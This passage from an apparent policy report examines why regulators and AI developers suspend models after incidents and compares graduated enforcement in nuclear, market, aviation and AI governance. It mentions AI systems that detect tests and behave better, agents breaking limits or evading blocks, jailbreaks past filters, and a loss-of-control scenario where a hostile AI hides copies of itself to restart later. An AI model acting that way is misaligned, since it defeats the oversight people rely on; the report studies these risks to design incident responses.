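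New powers would not necessarily make lesser measures more likely. Days before the Fable 5 order in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, which the order lacked. But a law that added only a power to block would still leave officials to choose between blocking a model and doing nothing.

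### Reports that nobody can grade

Officials may also have suitable powers but not know how serious an incident is. Jailbreaks vary so much in reach that someone who has never compared them will struggle to judge how bad a new one is, and may assume the worst as a precaution.

Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues that shows how hard it is to judge a risk in isolation. Each person was shown only one risk, which was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million. The average premium people offered to pay for insurance was the same for all three. People can make this mistake without strong emotion, and comparisons can reduce it. In related experiments, outrage about nuclear waste affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When researchers showed them how the risk compared with everyday ones, the effect shrank but still matched a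 2,000-fold difference.

Nuclear safety has had a common scale for decades. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper by Mengesha, points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories let organisations interpret an event quickly without arguing about terms during a crisis. The AI industry had no agreed scale for jailbreaks in June 2026, and Anthropic began drafting one with other companies only after the order.

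Without a shared scale for grading reports, institutions can also do too little. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the cybersecurity tests in July, for example, had never learned how significant the agents' behaviour in May was. Without such a scale, the response depends on the impressions of whoever receives the report, who may overestimate or underestimate the problem.

A scale would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 either, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the technique could unlock and would probably have graded it differently. They needed someone they both trusted to test the technique before the deadline.

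### Institutions that cannot learn from failure

Mengesha focuses on what happens after prevention fails. AI companies and governments have put most of their effort into testing models, setting conditions for release and restricting their use, and much less into preparing a joint response to accidents or learning from them. Mengesha argues that such institutions are "forced to rely almost exclusively and increasingly on preventive control", although prevention will sometimes fail.

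Mengesha writes about prevention in general, but the argument can be extended to explain suspensions. If nobody has decided who will investigate an incident, who will warn other companies and what would justify a restart, people have to improvise all of this while the system is running. Taking it offline returns them to the stage they have prepared for, before a model is approved.

Other fields assign these tasks in advance. The International Health Regulations require governments to report signs of an outbreak by fixed deadlines, and each sector of US critical infrastructure has a lead agency with a standing channel to its operators. Mengesha concedes that the capacity to carry out the health rules still falls short of the commitments. AI makes such preparation harder, because incidents don't fit neatly into categories and may unfold too fast for institutions to learn by trial and error.

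Mengesha blames incentives for the neglect. A company that prepares for failure bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. Keeping its plans vague also preserves its bargaining power with regulators. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in given scenarios, what would trigger each action and what resources would support it. Mengesha acknowledges that companies could file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out.

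Mengesha supports the argument with analogies rather than data on AI incidents, but OpenAI's September pause illustrates it fairly well. OpenAI imposed the broad halt after the automatic stop for a single run had failed, and it would have had less need to do so if the narrower response had been reliable.

### Politics and rivalry

A suspension can also serve purposes unrelated to the incident, such as punishing a company that officials dislike or showing voters that the government is in charge. Competitors and campaigners can encourage a suspension too. Sunstein describes how interest groups stress the worst case because they know it will get attention, as when environmental groups wanted federal agencies to discuss worst cases in their impact statements. He does not think this is always bad, since a real danger may need publicity before anyone acts on it.

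If politics drives suspensions, institutions are likely to treat similar risks differently depending on whose product is involved. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans in June to put the same export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Together with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, this is the best evidence that politics played a part. Officials responded that rival models were less capable than Mythos.

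Rivalry between companies is harder to establish. Amazon raised the alarm, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Officials' later actions also make it less likely that they acted simply out of hostility to Anthropic. They asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month, and in October they responded to Anthropic's false visa forms and police tip by demanding disclosure. Hostility may have made officials less willing to accept Anthropic's assurances, even if it was not the reason they acted.

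### Pressures on developers

Liability gives developers another reason to suspend a system entirely. Like blame, it falls more heavily on those who leave a harmful product in use than on those who withhold a useful one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser recount that litigation over the diet-drug combination fen/phen, which damaged heart valves, led to billions of dollars in damage awards. But when the family of a patient with cancer sought access to an experimental drug, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that there was no constitutional right to it. An AI company that leaves a model running after a warning risks creating written evidence that a victim's lawyer could use against it. The imbalance is probably smaller for AI than for medicines, because business customers may have contractual claims when a service is withdrawn.

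A large, simple measure may help a company's reputation. "We have paused training" is easy to understand, whereas few outsiders can judge whether a new filter is any good. A pause may also help the company keep worried employees.

The simplest reason is convenience. Staff can switch off a system without knowing what is wrong with it, but to make a targeted fix they have to find the cause, change the system, and check that the change works without blocking too many harmless requests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused a whole class of runs and then reviewed them one by one. That order made sense because the company did not yet know which runs were safe, though the pause would have been harder to defend if no review had followed.

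### What holds institutions back

A developer that stops loses revenue immediately, while its rivals keep working. Mengesha observes that the private rewards in AI come from speed and being first, and that companies resist written triggers because they limit managers' discretion. This helps explain why developers, who have the widest choice of measures, have tended to stop late.

Governments are also reluctant to harm an industry they want to lead the world. Rozenshtein thought Washington had good reason to settle the Fable 5 dispute quickly, because a long ban could weaken confidence in American AI as a whole. Organised pressure adds to this reluctance. Concern about slow US drug approvals led to faster reviews in the 1990s, and more than 100 security professionals eventually signed the letter against the Fable 5 order. Suspending a popular product gives people a reason to lobby for its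 return, while withholding an unreleased one mostly does not.

Weaver found that politicians will sometimes give up discretion to escape blame, even when keeping it would let them claim credit. A fixed rule for when to suspend and when to restrict could likewise appeal to officials, who could point to it if things go badly. A manager who expects to want an exception may have more to lose from such a rule.

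### Which explanations fit the cases

The Fable 5 order fits all six explanations, so it is little help in choosing between them. Comparisons where one thing changed and much else stayed the same are more informative.

Cruise is the best of these examples because California's DMV had the same powers when it asked for a smaller fleet as when it suspended the permits. The second crash was worse, so severity was part of the reason, but the DMV had also stopped trusting the company's information. The Grok case similarly supports the explanation that institutions suspend when they lack lesser measures. Britain and the EU, which could threaten X with large fines, opened investigations, while Malaysia, which had less leverage, blocked Grok.

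Italy's case is harder to explain, because neither vividness nor missing powers explains why the Garante treated Grok more mildly than ChatGPT. The authority may have learned from experience, which would support Mengesha, but it had also stopped DeepSeek in 2025. Or it may have been content to let other regulators deal with X.

Missing instruments and missing information are therefore the best-supported explanations, since in some cases the response varied with the powers or information available. Blame avoidance and probability neglect may be just as important, but they concern motives, and a frightened, self-protective or careful official can issue the same order. Boerbaitz makes this objection to Hood's work, arguing that an official who is avoiding blame will give the same public reasons as one who is trying to govern well. Hood replies that the distinction doesn't always matter, because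 a defensive decision can also be a good one. It does matter for reform, because a severity scale would help an official who lacks information and do little for one who fears a congressional hearing. Internal records could distinguish the two if they showed whether anyone had asked how likely the harm was or what narrower measures would achieve.

"Control-first" is a safer description of a stop than "reflex" because it leaves open how much thought went into the decision. "Reflex" is fair only when someone orders a stop without considering alternatives. The Garante acted ten days after the ChatGPT leak, which is fast for a regulator but hardly a reflex. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts looks like a reflex when staff apply it, but the company thought about the rule beforehand. The Fable 5 order is closer to a reflex, mainly because it included Mythos 5, which the reported fault did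 not affect, and because it gave no reason why a narrower order would fail. But officials spent hours on the telephone first, and they may have reasoned from the worst case in a way that Sunstein would accept.

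## Graduated enforcement in theory and in other industries

AI regulators most clearly lack intermediate measures and ways of grading failures. Regulators of nursing homes, nuclear plants, stock markets and aircraft have had decades to develop both. Their approaches range from a general theory of enforcement to rules that assign a response to each size of problem.

### The enforcement pyramid

The most influential account of graduated enforcement, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, an inspector explains a rule and tries to persuade the firm to follow it. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, then to criminal penalties or the removal of the firm's licence (Regulatory Frontlines, *Responsive regulation in practice*, 2020). The base is wide because the regulator should settle most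 cases there. A firm that starts to cooperate can expect milder treatment again.

Persuasion works better when the firm knows the regulator can escalate. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, writes that showing this capacity motivates firms to solve problems cooperatively at the base of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, writes that a tax authority people regard as legitimate will rarely need its harshest powers, because most taxpayers comply once they know those powers exist.

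A severe sanction alone is a weak threat, however, because firms doubt that the regulator will use it. Suppose a care home would have to spend £200,000 on extra night staff to comply, and losing its licence would cost it £5 million. If the regulator can only remove the licence, the owner may guess that it would do so for understaffing one time in 100, because all the residents would have to move. The expected loss is then £50,000, which is less than the cost of the staff. If the regulator could also impose a £400,000 fine, and would do so three times in four, the expected loss would rise to £350,000 and hiring the staff would be cheaper. The threat of removing the licence still helps to deter owners from ignoring the fine.

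Researchers have tested parts of this theory more often than the whole. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) note that Ayres and Braithwaite based their ideas on a lot of evidence, but that hardly anyone had tested the overall theory. They distinguish a "tit for tat" version, in which the regulator answers cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness, from a "restorative justice" version, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing the harm. A regulator could do well at one and badly at the other, so a single measure of "responsiveness" can mislead.

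*Enhanced Enforcement Outcomes Through a Responsive Regulation Approach to Sales Tax Enforcement* reports one of the more direct tests of graduated enforcement. Officials worked closely with businesses that had evaded sales tax and postponed harsher punishment as long as a business cooperated and tried to comply. The study found that this approach had a much larger effect than the one it was compared with. But the study was a quasi-experiment without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

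Evidence is mixed on whether regulators should begin gently. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested several messages on building contractors who had to certify that they followed lead-paint safety rules. A punitive message improved compliance most, even though the agency put no new resources into enforcement. Among chemical manufacturers that discharge wastewater, a more cooperative relationship with the regulator led to better environmental management. Neither study settles the question, because neither followed a regulator as it moved step by step up the enforcement pyramid. The lead-paint result partly fits the theory, since contractors responded to the threat of penalties without the agency imposing more of them.

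The pyramid is also demanding for inspectors to apply. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, examined whether three of its assumptions hold in practice: that there is a correct enforcement style for each case, that inspectors can apply it, and that they can control its unintended effects. The evidence review in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) concludes that inspectors need training or written guidance to use the discretion the theory gives them. Without either, they risk treating similar firms differently or favouring some of them. Differences between agencies or countries can also lead to inconsistent treatment, as when European data-protection authorities responded very differently to ChatGPT.

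### Starting higher up

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, criticise the enforcement pyramid for concentrating on how a firm responds to the regulator. A tougher sanction may not help if a firm breaks a rule because its competitors do or because it doesn't understand the rule. The regulator also has to detect a violation before it can respond. One of their examples is a British government department that struggled to adjust its inspections because it deployed its inspectors too inflexibly. They want regulators to consider the firm's culture, the regulator's own constraints, how different tools interact, and whether the whole system is working.

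Baldwin and Black also object that climbing the pyramid step by step may be wrong when the potential harm is catastrophic. The regulator may then have to go straight to the upper levels. A regulator learns about a firm from each step that fails, but this is useful only if the failure is not itself catastrophic.

Braithwaite presumes that a regulator should start at the base, even in very serious matters such as a nuclear operator that has flouted its safety duties. He would override that presumption only for compelling reasons. He thinks an attacker who vows to find his victim again and kill her should be locked up. So both sides accept that a regulator may start high, and they disagree mainly about how much justification it needs. Neither offers a threshold that an official could apply to a new technology. Starting with dialogue doesn't always mean leaving an AI system running, because a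 regulator can talk to a company while its system is switched off.

### The proportionality test, step by step

Courts in the EU, the UK, Canada and many other places can review whether an official order is proportionate. Under the pyramid, a regulator normally tries a mild measure before a severe one, but a court applying the proportionality test asks whether a milder measure would have been enough, even if no one tried it. An authority can therefore lawfully start by ordering a stop if it can show that no milder measure would be enough.

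Suppose a bank's chatbot serves two million customers and has shown 40 of them somebody else's account balance. The data-protection authority orders the bank to switch the chatbot off until further notice, and the bank challenges the order in court.

The court first asks whether the order has a legitimate aim important enough to justify limiting the bank's rights. Protecting private financial data clearly qualifies. The court then asks whether the order is *suitable*, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. This order is suitable because a chatbot can't leak balances while it is switched off. Shutdown orders will nearly always pass both tests.

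The order must also be *necessary*, meaning that no less restrictive measure would have protected customers about as well. If the bank's logs show that all 40 leaks happened after a customer uploaded a document, the authority could have ordered the bank to disable uploads, and the full shutdown fails the test. If nobody knows the cause yet, no narrower measure would reliably protect customers as well, and the shutdown passes. A proportionate order can therefore become disproportionate once the bank finds the cause, which is a good reason to give the order a review date instead of imposing it "until further notice".

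Finally, the court weighs the benefits against the harms. Blind customers may depend on the chatbot because the bank's app doesn't work with their screen readers. If they can use the telephone instead, a week-long shutdown is probably acceptable. A year-long shutdown to prevent a few more leaked balances would be much harder to defend.

Officials can pass the necessity step too easily by defining the aim as "no leaks at all", which only a shutdown can guarantee. The outcome then depends on the final weighing, where judges often defer to the government, especially on national security. In 2013, however, the UK Supreme Court applied this test and struck down a Treasury order that had cut off Iran's Bank Mellat from London's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme. One reason was that the Treasury hadn't justified singling out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed.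 Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the Fable 5 order, but American courts have no general proportionality test.

### Five columns for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies heavily on measurement in its graduated enforcement. Since 2000 it has evaluated every operating reactor each quarter, using its inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that the owners report (Lochbaum, 2024, *Reactor Performance*).

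The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades each finding by its safety significance as green (very low), white (low), yellow (moderate) or red (high). For many reactor faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, from one to just under ten in a million is white, from ten to just under 100 in a million is yellow, and 100 in a million or more is red.

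The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) gives the method. Suppose that a reactor normally has a 20-in-a-million yearly chance of core damage, and that a broken backup pump raises this to 220 in a million until someone repairs it. If the pump is broken for a tenth of the year, the average for the year is

0.1 × 220 + 0.9 × 20 = 40 in a million.

This is 20 in a million above normal, so the finding is yellow. If workers had repaired the pump after four days, the increase would have been about 2 in a million, and the finding would have been white. So the grade depends on both how dangerous the fault was and how long the owner let it last.

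The colours then determine the column in the *action matrix*. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (revised May 2026) sets out the matrix's current rules.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings, or white ones that the owner found itself | Standard inspections |
| 2 | Other white findings | Extra inspection of the owner's analysis and repairs |
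| 3 | One yellow finding | Broader inspection; a senior regional official meets the owner |
| 4 | Several yellow findings or one red | Much deeper inspection, an outside review of safety culture, written commitments, and possibly an order to shut down |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will run the plant safely | Shutdown order |

The NRC expects a reactor to pass through column 4 before column 5 but doesn't require it. The matrix also allows the agency to take any other necessary action under nuclear law. A senior official must approve any departure from the listed responses and inform the commissioners. These rules let the NRC act as needed in an emergency but make it harder for staff to be lenient or severe without explanation.

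To leave column 4, an owner must complete the actions listed in a letter from the NRC, which the agency wants to be "as clear and objective as possible". The reactor stays in column 4 until inspectors confirm the work, even if no findings remain open. The NRC may then keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years. White findings that owners discover themselves don't move a reactor out of column 1, which gives owners a reason to look for faults.

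Nearly all reactors stay near the bottom of the ladder. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of 95 reactors in column 1, five in column 2 and none higher. Lochbaum calculated each reactor's average column from late 2000 to the end of 2023. The overall average was 1.22, and the worst performer, Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, averaged 2.28.

The matrix can make an owner take a decline seriously. When performance at a nuclear plant in Arizona began to slip, the owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The move to column 2 brought extra inspections, which found more such problems. As the reactors dropped into columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced the plant's senior managers.

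A good rating can also be wrong, and under graduated enforcement regulators can respond only to problems that inspectors find. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was rated a good performer until March 2002, when workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Finding and grading faults takes a lot of work. Each reactor receives thousands of hours of inspection, and an experienced inspector needs another 18 to 24 months of training before doing independent risk analyses. In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes that will cut total standard inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing the reactors' improved performance and inspections that found very little. That may be reasonable, but less inspection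 will also produce fewer findings, so continued green ratings will be weaker evidence of safety than before.

Grading is also slow. The NRC allows itself 255 days after discovering a problem to settle its colour. This is tolerable because the owner has usually corrected the fault by then, and the colour mainly determines how closely the NRC will watch the plant afterwards. The action matrix is a tool for supervising companies over months and years, so a version for AI would not have helped an official decide what to do about Fable 5 on a Friday afternoon.

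### Circuit breakers in the stock market

US stock exchanges use graduated trading halts for situations that require a response within seconds. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops across all exchanges for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 pm, shortly before the usual close, only a 20% fall stops trading, according to JD Supra.

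Every step of this ladder halts trading completely, and the steps differ mainly in how long the halt lasts. The exchanges don't need to know why prices are falling before they halt trading, because the halt is meant to give people time to find out. The only condition for ending the shorter halts is that 15 minutes have passed.

The exchanges had to revise the thresholds over time. When they introduced the breakers after the crash of October 1987, they set the thresholds as falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a far smaller percentage. The breakers first stopped trading on 27 October 1997, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) studied how well they had worked. The exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10%. But in the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices plunged and recovered within minutes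 without reaching that level. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) recounts that most people thought a halt would have helped. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and adopted the broader S&P 500.

The 7% breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed, according to *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges. The federation represents the exchanges that run such breakers. Four halts in one crisis are also a small sample, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without them.

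China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt for falls of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the thresholds were so close, investors had reason to sell as the market neared the first one, before trading stopped. Both breakers tripped on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the system. An automatic stop can make a crisis worse if people rush to act before it takes effect.

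### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted the 737 MAX rather than grounding it. On 7 November it issued an *airworthiness directive*, a binding instruction that required airlines to tell pilots how to recognise and counteract the fault. The 737 MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on new software.

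In a risk analysis finished on 3 December, the FAA estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, FlightGlobal reports. The analysis put total deaths at 2,920.9, according to Gizmodo. The public learned of the analysis only a year later, when a House committee released it.

The estimate already assumed that the directive would work well. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. At that failure rate, 15 crashes would imply about 1,500 malfunctions across the fleet. If ten crews in 100 failed instead, the same simple calculation would give 150 crashes.

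Such a precise figure had little basis. An engineer who had used the FAA's method in another case told The Columbian that it makes something qualitative look quantitative. He had asked several pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a particular failure. Their answers varied hugely, so he settled on 1 in 100 as a reasonable estimate. Boeing had more relevant evidence. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic, but the company withheld this from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

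On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had.

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA later that year, defended its December decision not to ground the aircraft. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient. That view was defensible on the FAA's own figures. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying at the time. If the 15 projected crashes are spread evenly over a fleet of 4,800 and a life of 30 to 45 years, the chance of another crash between 3 December and 10 March is only about 1%. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but the true risk was more likely far higher than its estimate.

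The FAA's mistake was to rely on a lesser measure without checking whether it worked. It could have timed ordinary airline crews in simulators. Once the directive was in force, airlines and regulators probably wouldn't learn that crews couldn't cope until another emergency happened in flight. Starting with a milder measure is much safer when the first sign of its failure is a warning light or a small fine rather than a crash.

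### How far AI meets the same conditions

AI regulators could already make some use of the pyramid. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they release new ones every few months, so a regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly and can reward or punish their past conduct. The sanctions at the top of the pyramid are less dependable. The EU can order a recall but had never done so by mid-September 2026, and the US government had to improvise with export controls. In many of the incidents that Perez analysed, nobody had the authority to require a stop.

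AI is furthest behind other industries in repeated inspection. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Outside experts have examined AI companies' internal systems mainly in one-off reviews that the companies agreed to. Government bodies test models but don't regularly monitor how companies train and use them. In a pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses, which suggests that regular inspections would find more.

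AI companies have many indicators, such as monitor alerts, blocked requests and the share of test runs in which a model breaks its limits. But these numbers come from the companies' own systems, and changing a monitor's settings can double the number of alerts even if the model stays the same. The industry has no equivalent of the S&P 500, which is public and isn't calculated by the firms being regulated. A company's own indicator can still be good enough to trigger a brief pause at that company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts resembles a circuit breaker, and it doesn't require other companies to use the same scale. However, unlike a market-wide halt, which applies to every trader at once, one company's pause doesn't stop its competitors.

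Known failure rates will be the hardest to supply. An NRC analyst can compare a broken pump with decades of records on similar pumps and with a model of that particular reactor. A new AI model may behave differently from the last one, so analysts have almost no record to judge it by. It may also detect a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Some AI failures are also caused deliberately, and publishing a jailbreak can make it far more common overnight, whereas publishing a description of a pump failure doesn't make other pumps fail. Any estimate of how often an AI safeguard will fail is likely to resemble the FAA's 1 in 100 more than the NRC's figures for pumps.

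AI also resembles the 737 MAX in that every copy of a model has the same flaw. One incident is a warning about all the copies, while a broken pump at one nuclear plant may be little evidence of problems at others. But a developer can change every copy it hosts within hours and test a new filter thousands of times before relying on it, whereas the FAA had to trust that crews around the world would read a directive and react correctly in an emergency. A developer that restricts a model instead of shutting it down therefore has much less excuse for not knowing whether the restriction works.

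## What a response ladder for AI incidents looks like

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control who uses it, how often, and for what kinds of request. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses this control as the basis of a toolkit for responding to incidents. The paper notes that very little public work had dealt with models that turn out to be dangerous after release. The toolkit contains most of the measures a ladder could use, but it doesn't put them in a fixed order.

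### The deployment-corrections toolkit

The toolkit has 20 measures in five categories.

| Category | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block a person or group; serve only an approved list | The full model, for everyone still allowed in |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | The same model in smaller amounts |
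| Limits on functions | Filter dangerous answers; shorten the text the model can handle at once; limit how far it acts alone | Everything but the limited function |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools | The permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut its power; delete it; bar its return until independent reviewers approve | Nothing, unless an older model replaces it |

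Developers can combine these measures. For example, a company could stop customers from retraining its model but still let outside auditors do so. The categories are only a rough guide to severity, since a cap of one prompt a day would hurt most businesses far more than a ban on medical uses. A ladder therefore has to rank specific measures rather than whole categories.

O'Brien and colleagues work through two invented cases. In one, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking.

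In the other case, somebody leaks a rival company's model, and people use it to write attacks that get past a developer's filters faster than the developer can fix them. The developer's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The developer's systems automatically remove users caught attacking, but many attacks go undetected. Staff consider keeping the service open only to approved customers, but the leaked model is good enough at hacking to take over those customers' accounts. The developer withdraws its model for everyone and restores it after training its defences against a copy of the leaked model. This response isn't control-first, because the developer began by removing individual attackers and had a specific reason to reject an approved list.

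O'Brien and colleagues also give an example of a trigger: evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would hold an emergency meeting, keep the model available to safety-critical users, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had a fix. Designing a harmless organism would also count if it required the same capabilities, so that the company could act before anyone was hurt.

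O'Brien and colleagues would automate a measure when people are too slow to apply it, such as a filter that has to block a pathogen design before the user reads it. People should still be able to act when no threshold has been crossed, because the thresholds will miss some dangers. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt production. Similarly, in the 2020 vaccine trials, the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. Restarting was harder, and AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues don't say who should hold these powers at an AI company. Making it easier to stop than to restart seems sensible for a single test run, but it could be very disruptive for a model that millions of people use.

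The toolkit doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access. It also becomes harder to use as customers come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to make sure their contracts allow them to impose restrictions.

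### Circuit breakers and planned escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers much worse incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It divides the recoverable ones into two types. In an *accidental* loss of control, no system is trying to escape; for example, many agents might compete for electricity and use it up before people can intervene. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

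An accidental spiral should end once someone breaks the connections that drive it, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are set up beforehand and easy to reset. He recommends planned escalation against adversaries because they can adapt to whatever people do. Progressively higher authorities approve each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

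| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: planned escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Kill switches, isolation, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation, AI systems that counter the rogue one |
| 1: limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting up national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with international coordination |
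| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

A false alarm in Class 2 could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable there, and that officials would need extremely strong evidence before acting. At lower levels, he wants the breaker to disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails.

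His main contribution to the design of a ladder may be his rule that officials should not lift a measure merely because the system has gone quiet, since doing so may restore the conditions that started the incident. A hostile system could hide copies of itself on consumer devices and program them to restart when the news shows that restrictions are easing. After an accidental incident, he suggests restarting the system in a restricted "safe mode" while staff look for remaining faults.

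People may not know which type of incident they have. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and he describes accidental cases that look like deliberate action by an AI system. One solution is to use a circuit breaker first for both types and work out the cause before resetting it. A mistaken diagnosis would then delay only the restart, because the system would already have been stopped.

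Nobody has tried the framework on an incident of the size it was meant for. The AI incidents of 2026 would be Class 0 at most, since developers could stop them without shutting down anyone's infrastructure. The distinction still helps with these smaller incidents. For example, a company can automatically reset a limit on how fast its agents act, but it shouldn't automatically reset a block on an agent that has tried to evade one.

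### China's four phases

Chinese emergency law divides the handling of any disaster into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Official guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four levels of severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) proposes that developers also commit in advance to particular safeguards for each level of dangerous capability.

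These phases show when to act but not how severely. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers "suspend or restrict" access to critically dangerous models. This leaves open whether to suspend or restrict, which a ladder is supposed to settle. They focus more on prevention, and compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

A ladder could still borrow measures designed for before and after an incident. For the period before, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's voluntary framework sets "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on a model's development or release. For the period after, Zhang and colleagues want developers to hold reviews that look for failures without blaming individuals, and to rehearse past incidents and near-misses. Staff are more likely to admit, for example,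 that they ignored an alert if they don't expect punishment.

Chinese regulators have also used a narrow measure, a limit on users in O'Brien and colleagues' terms. In early 2026 they restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of worries about data security. The country's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data.

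### The EU AI Act as a ladder

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can start by asking the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* page lists what such a request must state, including its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

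Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, but doesn't have to. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

If a developer ignores one of these requests, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

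The conditions for these measures don't become stricter as the measures become more severe. Before the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. Under the article, a restriction or recall has to meet only the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could argue that it can therefore act immediately in an emergency. A developer could reply that a recall isn't necessary until the Commission has considered milder steps. By mid-September 2026 the Commission had not ordered a recall, so nobody had tested either argument.

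The Act is strongest on gathering information, because it gives officials a way to find out what is wrong before they choose a measure. The US government had no such way when it acted against Fable 5. But Article 93 doesn't specify how long a restriction may last or what a developer must show to have it lifted. A regulator using the article as a response ladder would have to include both in the order.

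### California's rules for robotaxis

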